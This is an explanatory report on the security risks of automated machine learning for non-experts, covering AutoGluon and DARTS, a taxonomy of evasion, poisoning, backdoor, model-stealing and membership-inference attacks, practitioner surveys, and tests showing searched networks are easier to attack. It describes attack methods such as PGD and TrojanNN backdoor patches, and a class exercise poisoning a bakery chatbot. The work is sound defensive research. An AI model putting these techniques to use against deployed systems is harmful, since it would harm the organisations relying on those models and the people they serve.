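# Security risks of automated machine learning used by non-experts in critical domains

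## What automated machine learning does, and how models are attacked

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that automates some or all of the steps from raw data to a deployable model. A model here is a program whose behaviour is learned from examples. A bank, for instance, can give a learning algorithm its past loans, each marked as repaid or not, and get back a program that scores new applicants. Building a model by hand requires knowing which algorithm suits the data, how to prepare the data, and how to tell a good result from a lucky one. AutoML developers have long had people without this knowledge in mind. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012) presented one of the first such systems in *Auto-WEKA* and hoped it would help non-experts find algorithms and settings suited to their applications.

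A model can do well on its builder's data and still fail when someone attacks it. A non-expert, who may know hospital admissions or card fraud well but has no training in machine learning or its security, is poorly equipped to notice this weakness. Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021) singled out cybersecurity, finance and healthcare as domains where it matters in *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, which they believed to be the first study of the question.

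### From a spreadsheet to a working model

Suppose a hospital manager has a spreadsheet of past admissions. Each row is a patient, with columns for age, diagnosis, admission date and nurses' notes, and the last column records whether the patient came back within a month. The steps below are those of AutoGluon, an open-source library from Amazon. *AutoGluon-Tabular* (Erickson, Mueller and colleagues, 2020) shows the whole process in three lines of code, in which the user names a file and the column to predict.

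The software first identifies the type of problem. It treats text in the last column as a sign of classification, with one class for each distinct value. Numbers that seldom repeat indicate regression, the prediction of a quantity. It then sorts the other columns into numbers, categories, text and dates, and drops any that fit none of these, such as patient identifiers. Free text is converted into counts of short word sequences. AutoGluon fills in missing categories with "Unknown" rather than guessing a value, because a gap can carry information. For example, a blank under a blood test may mean that no doctor thought the test worth ordering.

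Next come the algorithm and its settings. Practitioners call these settings hyperparameters. They are the choices that training itself does not make, such as the number of neurons in a layer or the number of records that a branch of a decision tree must hold before it may split. Thornton and colleagues observed that many users pick an algorithm on reputation or intuitive appeal and leave the settings at their defaults, which can cost a great deal of accuracy. Their answer was to treat both choices as one problem: for a given dataset, find the algorithm and the settings that together make the fewest errors on data held back from training. They named it combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation, or CASH, and wrote it as

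$$A^{*}_{\lambda^{*}} \in \underset{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\ \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\ D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\ D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of available algorithms, $\Lambda^{(j)}$ is the set of possible settings for the $j$-th algorithm, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error rate. The software splits the data into $k$ equal parts, trains on all but one, measures the error on the part left out, and repeats until each part has been left out once. It looks for the algorithm and settings with the lowest average error.

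Auto-WEKA chose among 39 classification algorithms, each with its own settings, and several ways of selecting columns. There were too many combinations to try them all, so the program built a statistical forecast of how error depended on the settings. It used the forecast to pick the configuration with the largest expected improvement over the best so far, trained and scored it, updated the forecast, and repeated the process until its time budget ran out. One of the two search procedures that Thornton and colleagues tested picked every second configuration at random, in case the forecast was misleading. The program measured quality only by error on held-back rows of the same spreadsheet, so two configurations with equal error scored the same even if an attacker could fool one far more easily.

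AutoGluon mostly skips the search. *AMLB* (2022), a benchmark of AutoML frameworks, describes the library as combining a predetermined set of models without tuning hyperparameters, although tuning is available as an option. Erickson and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that CASH searches waste computing time on configurations that no sensible data scientist would consider. AutoGluon uses two kinds of boosted trees, random forests, a more heavily randomised variant of random forests, nearest neighbours, and a neural network of fixed design. It trains the dependable models first so that it produces something usable even under a tight time limit.

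The gain in accuracy comes from ensembling, which means combining many models' predictions. AutoGluon trains each type of model several times, leaving out a different chunk of the data each time, and collects predictions on the chunk left out. A second layer of models then trains on those predictions together with the original columns, and a last step takes a weighted combination of their predictions. The first-layer predictions must come from left-out rows, because otherwise the second layer would give too much weight to models that had merely memorised their training data. With six types of model, five chunks and two layers, each of the hospital's predictions relies on sixty trained models. The method works well on ordinary data. According to its developers, AutoGluon beat 99% of the participating data scientists in two public competitions after four hours of training.

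Deployment can be as simple as the third line of code, which runs the finished predictor on a file of new patients. It can also be a web interface where clinics across a region submit records and receive scores. The model may be identical in both cases, but the web interface gives many more people access to it, including some who are unknown to the hospital.

### How DARTS chooses a network's structure

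If the manager had wanted to classify chest scans, the hard choice would have been the structure, or architecture, of the neural network. Neural architecture search (NAS) is the part of AutoML that makes this choice by searching a defined set of candidates, called the search space. Even toy search spaces are large. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) uses one in which a network repeats a single small building block, or cell. The cell has four nodes and six links between them, and each link takes one of five operations. That makes $5^6 = 15{,}625$ structures, of which 6,466 are truly different.

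Early NAS methods searched by trial and error, which took a lot of computation. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) cites 2,000 days of processor time for a search by reinforcement learning and 3,150 for one by simulated evolution. The method it introduces, also called DARTS, needs a few days. DARTS has since become one of the most widely studied NAS methods, and much of the security research on models found by NAS involves it.

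DARTS avoids picking one operation per link until the very end. During the search every link applies all the candidate operations at once and adds up the results in proportions that the search can adjust:

$$\text{output}(x)=s_1\,o_1(x)+\dots+s_K\,o_K(x),\qquad s_k=\frac{e^{\alpha_k}}{e^{\alpha_1}+\dots+e^{\alpha_K}}$$

Here $o_1$ to $o_K$ are the candidate operations on one link, and $\alpha_k$ is the score of the $k$-th operation. The fraction turns the scores into shares $s_k$ that sum to one, and every link has its own set of scores. For example, a link might have three candidate operations: a convolution, which scans the image for local patterns; a skip connection, which passes its input forward unchanged; and pooling, which summarises neighbouring values. At equal scores, each contributes a third. If the search changes the scores to 2, 1 and 0, the shares become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09,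 so the link's output is mostly convolution. At the end of the search, DARTS keeps only the strongest operation on each link, here the convolution. In image networks, it also keeps only the two strongest incoming links to each node inside the cell.

Because the shares vary smoothly, DARTS can adjust them by gradient descent, the same downhill stepping that trains a network's ordinary weights. But the two sets of numbers depend on each other. A structure deserves judgement by how well it performs once trained, and training requires a structure. Liu and colleagues write this as a two-level objective:

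$$\min_{\alpha}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\left(w^{*}(\alpha),\alpha\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^{*}(\alpha) = \underset{w}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha)$$

The outer level looks for the scores $\alpha$ with the lowest loss (a measure of error) on validation data, and the inner level supplies the best weights $w$ for those scores, using the training data. Solved exactly, this would mean training the network to completion after every small change in $\alpha$. DARTS replaces that inner training with a single step and uses the gradient

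$$\nabla_{\alpha}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\left(w - \xi\,\nabla_{w}\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha),\ \alpha\right)$$

where $\xi$ is the size of the step. The algorithm then alternates: one update to the structure, one update to the weights. Setting $\xi$ to zero drops even the single step, which is faster and in Liu and colleagues' experiments gave worse networks. They knew of no guarantee that the procedure converges, though in practice it settled. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019), an independent study, describes the same alternation and the same one-step approximation. The saving may have a price in security, since Pang and colleagues argue that judging candidates before they finish training favours structures that are easier to attack.

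The resulting network differs from the blend that the search tuned, so Liu and colleagues discarded the search's weights. They ran DARTS four times from different random starting points, trained each resulting cell briefly from scratch, and picked the one with the best validation result. Then they stacked copies of it into a larger network and trained that in full. It misclassified 2.76% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The best evolved network had about the same error rate but took a thousand times as much computation.

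### Who uses which tool

The hospital manager would probably never run DARTS. Research NAS code is kept in public repositories, and its users are mostly machine-learning researchers who can read it, change the search space and retrain the result. It matters for non-experts because the best-known security measurements come from this code, run on image benchmarks such as CIFAR-10. Those measurements apply to a non-expert's model only to the extent that it also came from an architecture search, so they don't carry over to a stack of tree models trained on a spreadsheet.

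Open-source tabular libraries such as AutoGluon are closer to everyday practice. Their users need a little Python, and many are engineers or analysts working on their own problems. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (2026) applies AutoGluon to the maintenance of Scania lorries. Security teams are likely users too. *AutoML in Cybersecurity* (2025) benchmarks AutoML tools on malware, phishing, fraud and intrusion detection, where the people behind the data have a motive to deceive the model. It cites an earlier comparison in which commercial tools recognised the layout of the data, built new columns and helped to explain predictions, while open-source tools focused on training and selecting models.

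Code-free cloud services let the user upload a file, click through a few choices and receive a model that the provider hosts. Pang and colleagues named Microsoft Azure AutoML, Google Cloud AutoML and IBM Watson AutoAI as examples in 2021. These services are the most clearly aimed at people with no technical background, and they also show them the least of what happened between upload and result.

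With a language-model agent, the user describes the task in ordinary words, and a language model writes the training code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) mentions the components of such an agent, a language model and tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent has no fixed search space. It can call AutoGluon, download an existing network or write a new one, and two users with the same request may get different results. Its users range from programmers who want to save time to people who could not read the code it produces.

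It is hard to say how many people use each of these. A limited search found no non-vendor adoption figures for 2025 or 2026. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on AutoML in human resources, still cites a 2020 Forrester survey in which 61% of data and analytics decision-makers at companies already using AI had adopted AutoML. Because the figure covers only those companies, it is a poor guide to how many non-experts build models alone.

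### Five ways to attack a model

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues in March 2025, and this is apparently still the current edition. The taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to break (the system's availability, the integrity of its predictions, or privacy), what the attacker can control, and how much the attacker knows. An attack is white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the model, and black-box if the attacker can only send inputs and read answers. Five attacks recur in research on AutoML.

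| Attack | Attacker's goal | Access needed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A wrong prediction on an input of the attacker's choice | Control of that input, plus knowledge of the model or the ability to query it | A forged claim or malicious file passes as genuine |
| Poisoning | A worse model, or wrong answers on selected cases | The ability to add or change training records | The model becomes useless, or fails for chosen people or files |
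| Backdoor | A wrong prediction whenever a trigger is present | Control of training data, training code or the model, and later of an input | The model passes normal tests and fails on command |
| Functionality stealing | A working copy of the model | Queries | The owner loses exclusive use, and the copy helps to plan other attacks |
| Membership inference | Knowledge of whether a given record was in the training data | Usually queries | Private facts about a person come out |

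**Evasion** happens after deployment. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$, small enough to stay within a limit $\epsilon$, that makes the model $f$ assign the input $x + \delta$ to a class $t$ of the attacker's choosing. The standard method in research, projected gradient descent (PGD), gets there in many small steps. In the form that Jung and colleagues use, each step is

$$x_{n+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{\epsilon,x}\left(x_n - a\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x J(\theta, x_n, t)\right)$$

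where $J$ is the model's loss, $\theta$ stands for its weights and $a$ is the step size. The attack nudges every pixel in the direction that makes class $t$ more likely, then pulls back any pixel that has strayed further than $\epsilon$ from the original. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, no colour value moves by more than eight steps on a scale of 255, which a person looking at the picture may well not see. PGD needs the model's gradients and is therefore a white-box attack. Without them, an attacker can probe the model with queries, typically fewer than 1,000 for recent methods according to Vassilev and colleagues, or build the altered input against a substitute model and hope that it transfers.

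Criminals often use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 evasion attempts. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. The taxonomy applies to any type of data, and for tables it lists evasion of financial models, poisoning in healthcare and business applications, and privacy attacks on health data. Most of the research uses images, though, and what counts as "a small change" is obvious for an image but not for a column of diagnoses.

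**Poisoning** happens during training. The simplest method is to insert records with false labels. Subtler attacks leave the labels alone, which suits cases where someone else assigns them, such as when a security firm collects suspicious files from the public and labels them with antivirus software. Poisoning that degrades the whole model usually lowers its measured accuracy, but poisoning aimed at a few cases may not, because the model still handles everything else correctly. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over training. The real incidents they list, including attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, targeted systems that kept retraining on data from users. An AutoML pipeline that retrains every night on new submissions is exposed in the same way.

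A **backdoor** makes a model give a wrong answer when its input contains a trigger. In the first demonstration, in 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and relabelled them with a target class. The finished classifier handled clean images normally but assigned any image with the patch to that class. This attacker must control some training data and later be able to present the trigger. Pang and colleagues, by contrast, study an attacker who alters a finished model that the victim then adopts. The attacker trains the model to give correct answers on clean inputs and the target answer on triggered ones, so a buyer is unlikely to detect the backdoor by checking accuracy on clean data.

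In **functionality stealing**, the attacker sends inputs to a deployed model, records its outputs and trains a new model on the pairs. NIST's nearest term is model extraction, which also covers attempts to recover the original's weights or architecture. Pang and colleagues distinguish the two because a copy can behave like the original without having similar weights or architecture. Recovering a model exactly is impossible, and even guaranteeing a functionally equivalent copy is computationally infeasible in general, according to results that Vassilev and colleagues cite. An approximation is usually enough for the attacker. It may replace a service that the owner charges for, and the attacker can use its gradients to run PGD against an original that they could previously only query.

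**Membership inference** works because models tend to do better on records they have already seen. One of the simplest versions compares the model's loss on a record with its average loss on the training data. If the record's loss is lower, the attacker guesses that it was in the training set. Other versions need only the predicted label. This may matter little for a model trained on lorry sensor data, but if the training data come from a study of patients with a rare disease, an attacker who learns that someone's record was included also learns their diagnosis.

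## Which security decisions automation takes over

Building a model involves choices that help or hinder each of the five attacks. Poisoning depends on who could write to the training data, and functionality stealing depends on how much the deployed model's outputs reveal to outsiders. Someone who builds a model by hand makes these choices one at a time and can consider security at each one. AutoML automates some of these choices and leaves others to the user, who often doesn't notice making them.

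Users still do more of the work than the name AutoML suggests. *AutoML to Date and Beyond* (Karmaker, 2020) lists understanding the data, defining the prediction problem and creating a suitable training set among the vital steps that still need people. For *Whither AutoML?* (2021), Xin, Wu and colleagues interviewed 16 people who used AutoML at work. These users spent about half their time preparing data and did roughly 80% of the preparation tasks by hand. They used the tools mainly to tune settings and select models.

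### Seven questions about a new model

| Security question | Attacks it bears on | What a typical AutoML tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the training data come from? | Poisoning, backdoors | Leaves it to the user and accepts any readable file |
| Who gains from a wrong output? | Evasion, poisoning, backdoors | Never raises it |
| Which columns can an outsider control? | Evasion | Never raises it, but selects columns automatically |
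| Which pretrained parts does the model reuse? | Backdoors | Settles it automatically, mainly for images and text |
| What does the deployed model reveal? | Functionality stealing, membership inference | A hosted service sets the format, and a library leaves it to the user |
| How is the model tested? | All five | Settles it automatically, by error on held-back data |
| Who watches the model after release? | Evasion, poisoning through retraining | Some commercial platforms offer monitoring, and most libraries leave it to the user |

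These answers rest mostly on two evaluations. *AutoML in Cybersecurity* compared eight open-source tools, including AutoGluon. Xin and colleagues described the cloud services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, along with two commercial platforms, DataRobot and H2O Driverless AI. Neither study set out to look for security prompts, so "never raises it" means only that neither describes a tool that prompts the user about the decision. The vendors may also have changed their products in the five years since Xin and colleagues wrote, so their current documentation could show otherwise.

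AutoGluon can train on a spreadsheet without a record of who filled in its rows. *AutoML in The Wild* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2023) includes an interview with a software engineer who had worked on medical projects where one hospital held too few records, so the team had to combine patient data from several. The engineer worried about leaks between the hospitals. Each additional hospital also gives someone another place to alter records before training, and the combined file would look the same.

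A dataset does not show who would gain from a wrong output. Fraudulent card payments and broken lorry parts can both be marked in a column of zeros and ones, but only the fraud column describes people who would want to change the model's answer.

Automation takes over column selection more than any other security decision. *AutoML in Cybersecurity* describes a test in which tools had to recognise ransomware in network traffic records, including only families that were missing from the training data. Most tools had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on malicious and on harmless traffic) between 51% and 79%. AutoGluon scored 100%, but the researchers found that it had converted a timestamp column into numbers and that the resulting model relied heavily on it. Without the timestamp, accuracy fell to 86.94%.

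A specialist would probably have deleted that column at the start, because future attacks will have new dates. AutoGluon kept it because it predicted the labels well, which was the software's only criterion. That criterion would also favour a column that attackers can fill in however they like, if past attackers had filled it in carelessly. Some tools look for columns that reveal the label, but one data scientist told Xin and colleagues about using a platform that detected such a column only if its correlation with the label was about 99.99%.

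Pretrained parts matter less for spreadsheets, and the hospital manager's tree models are trained from scratch. An image or text service may start from a network that someone else trained, and a backdoor in that network could pass into the customer's model. How much the customer can find out about the model depends on the provider. In 2021, Amazon's service let users export the code and intermediate results, while Google's gave them no access to the model's internals. A data scientist at a small healthcare company spent a couple of hours inspecting a model from one cloud service before recognising its structure from a paper by the provider. The company had also failed to reproduce the advertised 94% accuracy, and eventually went back to building models by hand.

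Once the model is running, the form of its answers affects how much an outsider can learn about it. Exact probabilities help someone copy the model more than a bare label does. Users seldom seem to consider this. One exception in Sun and colleagues' interviews was a researcher at a small human-resources company, who gave clients simplified explanations partly to stop others from copying the company's idea.

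AutoML tools automatically test a model's accuracy on data like the training data, though some report little about even that. A data scientist who used one such platform in healthcare told Sun and colleagues that its only measure for classification was precision, the share of alarms that are correct. *AutoML in Cybersecurity* lists a lack of safeguards against attacks and changing data among the persistent problems of the tools it tested.

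Support for monitoring varies more between tools. DataRobot advertised monitoring as part of its product in 2021, while open-source libraries generally offered little help after training. Only four of Xin and colleagues' 16 participants reported monitoring their models, and two of those four used the tool's own features.

Fairness is a useful comparison for security because vendors have had good reason to take it seriously. Employers face laws against biased hiring, and several vendors sell fairness features. *Designing for Ethical AI* audited four code libraries, including AutoGluon, and four graphical tools, including DataRobot, on hiring data. Most relied on users to find and correct bias, few showed visible warnings, and few could monitor bias after deployment. Tools that leave such a well-publicised problem to users probably don't handle attacks much better.

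### A fraud model whose score stays the same

The numbers in this example are invented. An insurance manager uploads past claims, each labeled honest or fraudulent, to an AutoML service. The finished model catches 90 of the 100 fraudulent claims held back for testing. It also flags 30 honest claims, so 75% of its 120 alarms are correct. The manager then starts using the model.

Some fraudsters notice that their claims now go to an investigator. Suppose 40 out of every 100 adapt, perhaps by splitting one large claim into two small ones, and 80% of their claims that the model would otherwise have detected now pass. The model would have caught 36 of those 40 claims. It now misses about 29 of the 36, so the total it catches is

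$$90 - 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 40 = 61.2$$

or about 61 out of 100. If all the fraudsters adapted in the same way, it would catch 18.

The validation score is still 90% because the service calculated it from claims filed before the model existed, and rerunning the test would give the same number. The manager's daily figures are not much more help. For the same volume of claims, alarms fall from 120 to about 91, which looks like a drop in fraud. The share of alarms that are correct falls from 75% to 67%, which could easily be mistaken for bad luck.

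Retraining can make this worse. Nobody investigates the claims the model lets through, so the company's records list the missed fraud as honest. A service that retrains on those records every month learns to treat split claims as a sign of honesty. A fraud specialist might have asked beforehand which details a claimant can change, and sent a random sample of unflagged claims to investigators. The sample would have to be large, since fraud is rare among unflagged claims, but it would reveal missed cases. Both steps require someone to think about the claimants, but the upload screen shows only their data and doesn't prompt the user to do so.

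### What AutoML users worry about

Two of Xin and colleagues' participants were building fraud detectors. A product manager at a large retailer used a commercial platform that deployed and monitored the model automatically. The manager found it almost impossible to explain to business colleagues how the model decided on a transaction, because that meant first reading up on the algorithms behind it. A data scientist at a large financial company used a cloud service but deployed the model manually because it needed security vetting. Xin and colleagues mention no other security review.

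Several other participants built a second model by hand and compared the results, and six went back to manual development for projects where a failure would be serious. They did so to understand and justify the model, and their reasons didn't include attacks. These habits could still help with security, since a person who builds a second model has another chance to notice a suspicious column.

It is doubtful how far this applies to non-experts. The participants averaged five years of machine-learning experience, and only two had no formal training: the chief technology officer of a small software company and a manager in supply-chain procurement. The technology officer said AutoML had lengthened development because it suggested so many unfamiliar model types to explore. When Xin and colleagues asked whether an automatically or a manually built model would inspire more confidence if both performed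 equally well, the officer said it depended on who had used the tool.

Sun and colleagues interviewed 19 AutoML users in 2022, including three in healthcare and one in finance. They had two to 16 years of machine-learning experience. They complained that the tools were hard to customise, hard to inspect, and a risk to privacy. Thirteen of the 19 raised serious privacy concerns. One described a scenario close to membership inference, where a model trained at one hospital is sent to another and its parameters reveal what the training data looked like.

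The users protected their data in several ways. A health organisation in Kenya collected phone numbers but no names, addresses or ages. Some companies masked sensitive columns before their own analysts saw them, and others kept private data off cloud services. Two participants relied on the contract with the provider. These measures limit what can leak, but an attacker could still evade a model trained on fully anonymous data.

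Participants didn't mention evasion or poisoning among their complaints, even though Ting Wang, who co-wrote the study, had also worked on Pang and colleagues' paper on the security risks of AutoML. The interviewers asked about limitations in general, so participants may have known about attacks and found other problems more pressing. Either way, the participants were experienced and had time to think about what was wrong with their tools. Sun and colleagues also found that users with less expertise relied more on the platform's features and were less likely to devise workarounds, so a complete beginner would probably do less than anyone in the sample.

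All of these interviews took place before people could ask a language-model agent to build a model. An agent can do the data preparation that Xin and colleagues' participants did by hand, which can leave users with fewer occasions to look closely at their data.

### Whether specialists defend their models

Studies of specialists give only weak support for the assumption, made in the case against AutoML, that a specialist would have done better. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that most lacked the means to protect their machine-learning systems or to detect and respond to attacks.

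In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) asked 21 data scientists and engineers about the security of their models. The participants were recruited through a freelancing website and had at least a year of experience with predictive models at a company. Almost none had tested a model against attacks before release, or considered doing so, and none monitored a model for attacks afterwards.

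One reason was that practitioners learned only what their projects, courses and compliance rules required, which almost never included attacks on models. Some saw machine learning and security as separate fields. Those who had heard of the attacks often misunderstood them and looked for weaknesses in the wrong places. Employers also hadn't decided who was responsible for defending models, and they kept the machine-learning and security teams apart. Even practitioners who wanted to add a defence could find few that were ready for production.

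Some of these people had little reason to worry about attacks. One estimated property values and several forecast sales, and few outsiders would gain much by fooling such models. But others worked with bank customers' financial data or for defence clients, and they still did not monitor for attacks.

A larger survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), found similar levels of knowledge. Of the respondents, 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, 34.5% of security and 28.7% of attacks on machine learning. Only 17.3% reported all three. The true shares for security are probably lower, because the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and through online groups, including one for a software toolbox that tests models against attacks. Nine people who looked at the questionnaire also declined to take part, some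 because they felt they knew too little.

Grosse and colleagues found real cases of evasion and poisoning among their respondents, but ordinary security problems, such as stolen access and botnets, were more common and worried respondents more. Organisations had more defences when they were more exposed to attacks and when they thought they were more likely to become targets, so some specialists do defend their models when they see a reason to. Respondents who knew more about attacks on machine learning were also more concerned about them.

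For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals in machine learning or security and tested whether a background in either field was associated with concern about attacks. The association was statistically significant for both measures of security background ($p = 0.017$ and $0.035$) but for neither measure of machine-learning background ($p = 0.101$ and $0.056$). With 12 people and several tests, the difference between 0.035 and 0.056 means very little. The result is consistent with the larger survey but is weak evidence on its own.

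The academic half of the study was a teaching experiment in which fifteen students, most of them specialising in information security, attempted two hacking puzzles. In the harder one, they fed misleading messages to a bakery's chatbot, which learned from its conversations, until it mistook one product for another. Afterwards, more of the students rejected the idea that machine learning and security are unrelated. The industry and academic groups didn't answer the same questions, so the study provides little evidence of how they differ. But the results suggest that a person can grasp poisoning quickly by doing it, without years of training in machine learning.

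Practitioners' indifference may also be partly reasonable. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that their low to medium concern could reflect a small attack surface, since companies give outsiders little access to their models. This is plausible for a sales forecast used only inside the company, but less convincing for a model that screens claims for fraud, because every claimant supplies an input and learns the outcome.

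### What non-experts lose and what a platform could offer

What a non-expert loses by using AutoML depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose the hospital manager would otherwise have hired a data scientist. If that person resembled Mink and colleagues' participants, they would not have attacked the model to test it or watched for attacks later. The hospital then loses only the chance that the data scientist would have caught a problem anyway, which is a much smaller loss than that of a working defence. That chance still has some value, because someone who cleans data by hand may notice a column that should not be there, as the researchers eventually did with AutoGluon's timestamp.

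In other cases the hospital would have had no model without AutoML. The tool then creates a new target for attack, and there is no specialist's work to compare it with. It is unclear how common this is. *The Technological Emergence of AutoML* (2022), a survey of its use in industry, cites a report in which small and medium-sized firms named a lack of expertise, and of money to hire it, as obstacles to adopting AutoML. If those firms are typical, many of the people AutoML was meant to reach were still not building models in 2022. Tools that take instructions in plain language may have changed this since.

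Automation also makes responsibility harder to assign. In the companies that Mink and colleagues studied, nobody was clearly responsible for defending a model, but there was usually a machine-learning team and a security team who could have agreed on who was. A non-expert's office may have neither team. Some participants in Sun and colleagues' study kept important decisions away from AutoML because it is difficult to say who is at fault when the result is wrong. The law may assign responsibility in a way that the people involved never discussed.

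AutoML could still improve security. Practitioners lack time, training and ready-to-use defences, and a platform could supply all of these to every customer at once. Its engineers could build a safeguard once and switch it on by default, which would benefit even users who had never heard of evasion. Platforms already handle other chores this way. One participant in Xin and colleagues' study praised a tool that wrote the documentation needed for legal compliance.

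Small companies may already benefit from a provider's conventional security. The human-resources researcher in Sun and colleagues' study preferred a large cloud service to the company's own server because a start-up could not afford a dedicated security team. Grosse and colleagues' respondents worried more about conventional attacks than about attacks on models, so a provider that stops intruders well may be solving the larger problem. Several other participants in Sun and colleagues' study disagreed and kept their data on their own machines. Both views are reasonable, since a large provider defends its servers better but also holds many customers' data.

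Defaults work best where the right answer is the same for every customer. A provider can limit how fast strangers send queries without knowing anything about insurance, but it has to ask to learn that claimants choose how to split their claims, which a spreadsheet doesn't show. Shared defaults also help attackers, who can open an account with the same service and build a similar model to practise on. In the fraud example, a platform with good monitoring could warn the insurer that alarms had dropped from 120 to 91, but the insurer would still have to investigate unflagged claims to learn whether fraud had fallen or the model had stopped detecting it.

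## Searched and hand-designed image models under the same attacks

Even a careful user could end up with a vulnerable model if architecture search favours designs that are easy to attack. Pang and colleagues tested whether it does by running the same five attacks on ten searched and seven hand-designed image classifiers. The searched models were generally more vulnerable to all five. The results appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2022 and the networks are older, so the figures describe an earlier generation of models.

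### Seventeen networks and one training recipe

The hand-designed group includes VGG, a plain stack of convolutions; ResNet, which adds skip connections around small groups of layers; and DenseNet, which links all its layers with skip connections. The searched group includes DARTS, several of its variants and a method based on simulated evolution. One of the ten methods, Random, draws an architecture from the search space without any real searching. That space resembles the one DARTS uses and offers ten operations.

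Pang and colleagues used three datasets of 32 by 32 pixel images: CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100, which is similar but has 100 finer classes; and ImageNet32, a shrunken 60-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection. They trained every network for 600 passes through the data with the same optimiser and learning rate. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the hand-designed models were 95.1% to 96.8% accurate and the searched models 96.7% to 97.2%. A searched model was the most accurate on each of the three datasets, so a user going by accuracy alone would have chosen a searched model each time.

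Using the same training recipe for both groups makes the comparison fairer, because differences in training can change how a network responds to attack. The recipe may still suit one group better than the other, since 600 passes is the standard training length for DARTS networks on CIFAR-10. The ten searched models also use the same operations, and several were produced by variants of the same method, so they provide less evidence about automated design than ten independent models would.

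### Evasion

Pang and colleagues ran PGD, the many-step evasion attack, on 1,000 test images with two targets. In the easy case, the attack had to move an image into the class that the model ranked second, and in the hard case, into the class that it ranked last. The attack could change each colour value by at most 8/255.

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded against the searched models more than 90% of the time in the easy case and more than 75% in the hard case. For the DARTS network, the rates were 100% and 86.7%. Success rates against the hand-designed models were lower and varied more.

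These attacks ran for only three steps in the easy case and seven in the hard one, so they partly measure how quickly a model can be fooled. Pang and colleagues also varied the size of the permitted change, this time counting any wrong answer as a success. The attack succeeded less often against the hand-designed models at every size, but the gap shrank as the changes grew because its success rate approached 100% against both groups.

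The searched models also tended to fail on the same images. With a limit of 4/255 and the hard target, more than 300 of the 1,000 images led to successful attacks on seven searched models, compared with fewer than 10 for seven hand-designed models. The comparison slightly favours the hand-designed group because it had only seven models, so attacks had to succeed on all seven for an image to count, but this can't explain such a large difference. The overlap suggests that switching from one searched architecture to another would protect few of the vulnerable images. It doesn't show that one altered image would fool many models, because Pang and colleagues built a separate altered image for each model.

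Pang and colleagues also ran a black-box attack on CIFAR-10. At each step, it sends the model 400 slightly varied copies of an image and uses the outputs to work out how to change the image next. The searched models were again easier to fool, especially in the hard case. This setup is closer to what someone attacking a hosted service would face, although 400 queries per step would stand out to a provider that tracked them.

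### Poisoning, backdoors, stealing and privacy

To test poisoning, Pang and colleagues gave random wrong labels to up to 40% of the training images. With 20% of the CIFAR-100 labels wrong, the searched models lost 4 percentage points more accuracy than the hand-designed ones, and the difference grew as the share of wrong labels rose. They trained these models for 50 passes through the training data instead of 600, so the difference might not be the same after full training.

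An attacker who controls a fifth of the labels could probably do more damage by choosing which ones to change. The test is a better model of careless labelling, which a non-expert is more likely to face than sabotage. If the result holds elsewhere, searched networks tolerate bad labels somewhat less well than hand-designed ones.

The backdoor test used TrojanNN, an attack on finished models. It picks a few neurons near the model's output, generates a small patch that strongly activates them, and retrains the model with that patch as the trigger. The patch in this test was a semi-transparent square three pixels wide. On CIFAR-10, it worked almost every time against most of the searched models, and their accuracy on clean images fell by less than 3 percentage points. For DARTS, the patch worked 99.9% of the time and accuracy on clean images fell by 2.7 points.

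When TrojanNN targeted more neurons, the patch's success rates on searched and hand-designed models became more similar, but the difference in how much clean accuracy they lost grew. Hand-designed models lost more clean accuracy than searched models did when the attacker gave them a reliable backdoor.

For functionality stealing, Pang and colleagues used average cross-entropy to measure how far the copies' predictions differed from the originals', with a lower number meaning a closer copy. They first gave each copy the same architecture as its victim, and the copies of searched models were closer than those of hand-designed models on all three datasets. They then mixed architectures on CIFAR-10, with 8,000 queries per attack.

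| Victim | ResNet copy | DenseNet copy | DARTS copy | ENAS copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (hand-designed) | 1.286 | 1.509 | 1.377 | 1.455 |
| DenseNet (hand-designed) | 1.288 | 1.245 | 1.231 | 1.381 |
| DARTS (searched) | 1.272 | 1.115 | 1.172 | 1.125 |
| ENAS (searched) | 1.259 | 1.050 | 1.115 | 1.151 |

In every column, both searched victims have lower values than both hand-designed ones. The difference is tiny when the attacker uses ResNet for the copy and much larger with DenseNet, so the attacker's choice of architecture matters too. All the copies were rough. The best scored 1.05, compared with 2.30 for a copy that ignores the image and gives each of the ten classes an equal chance.

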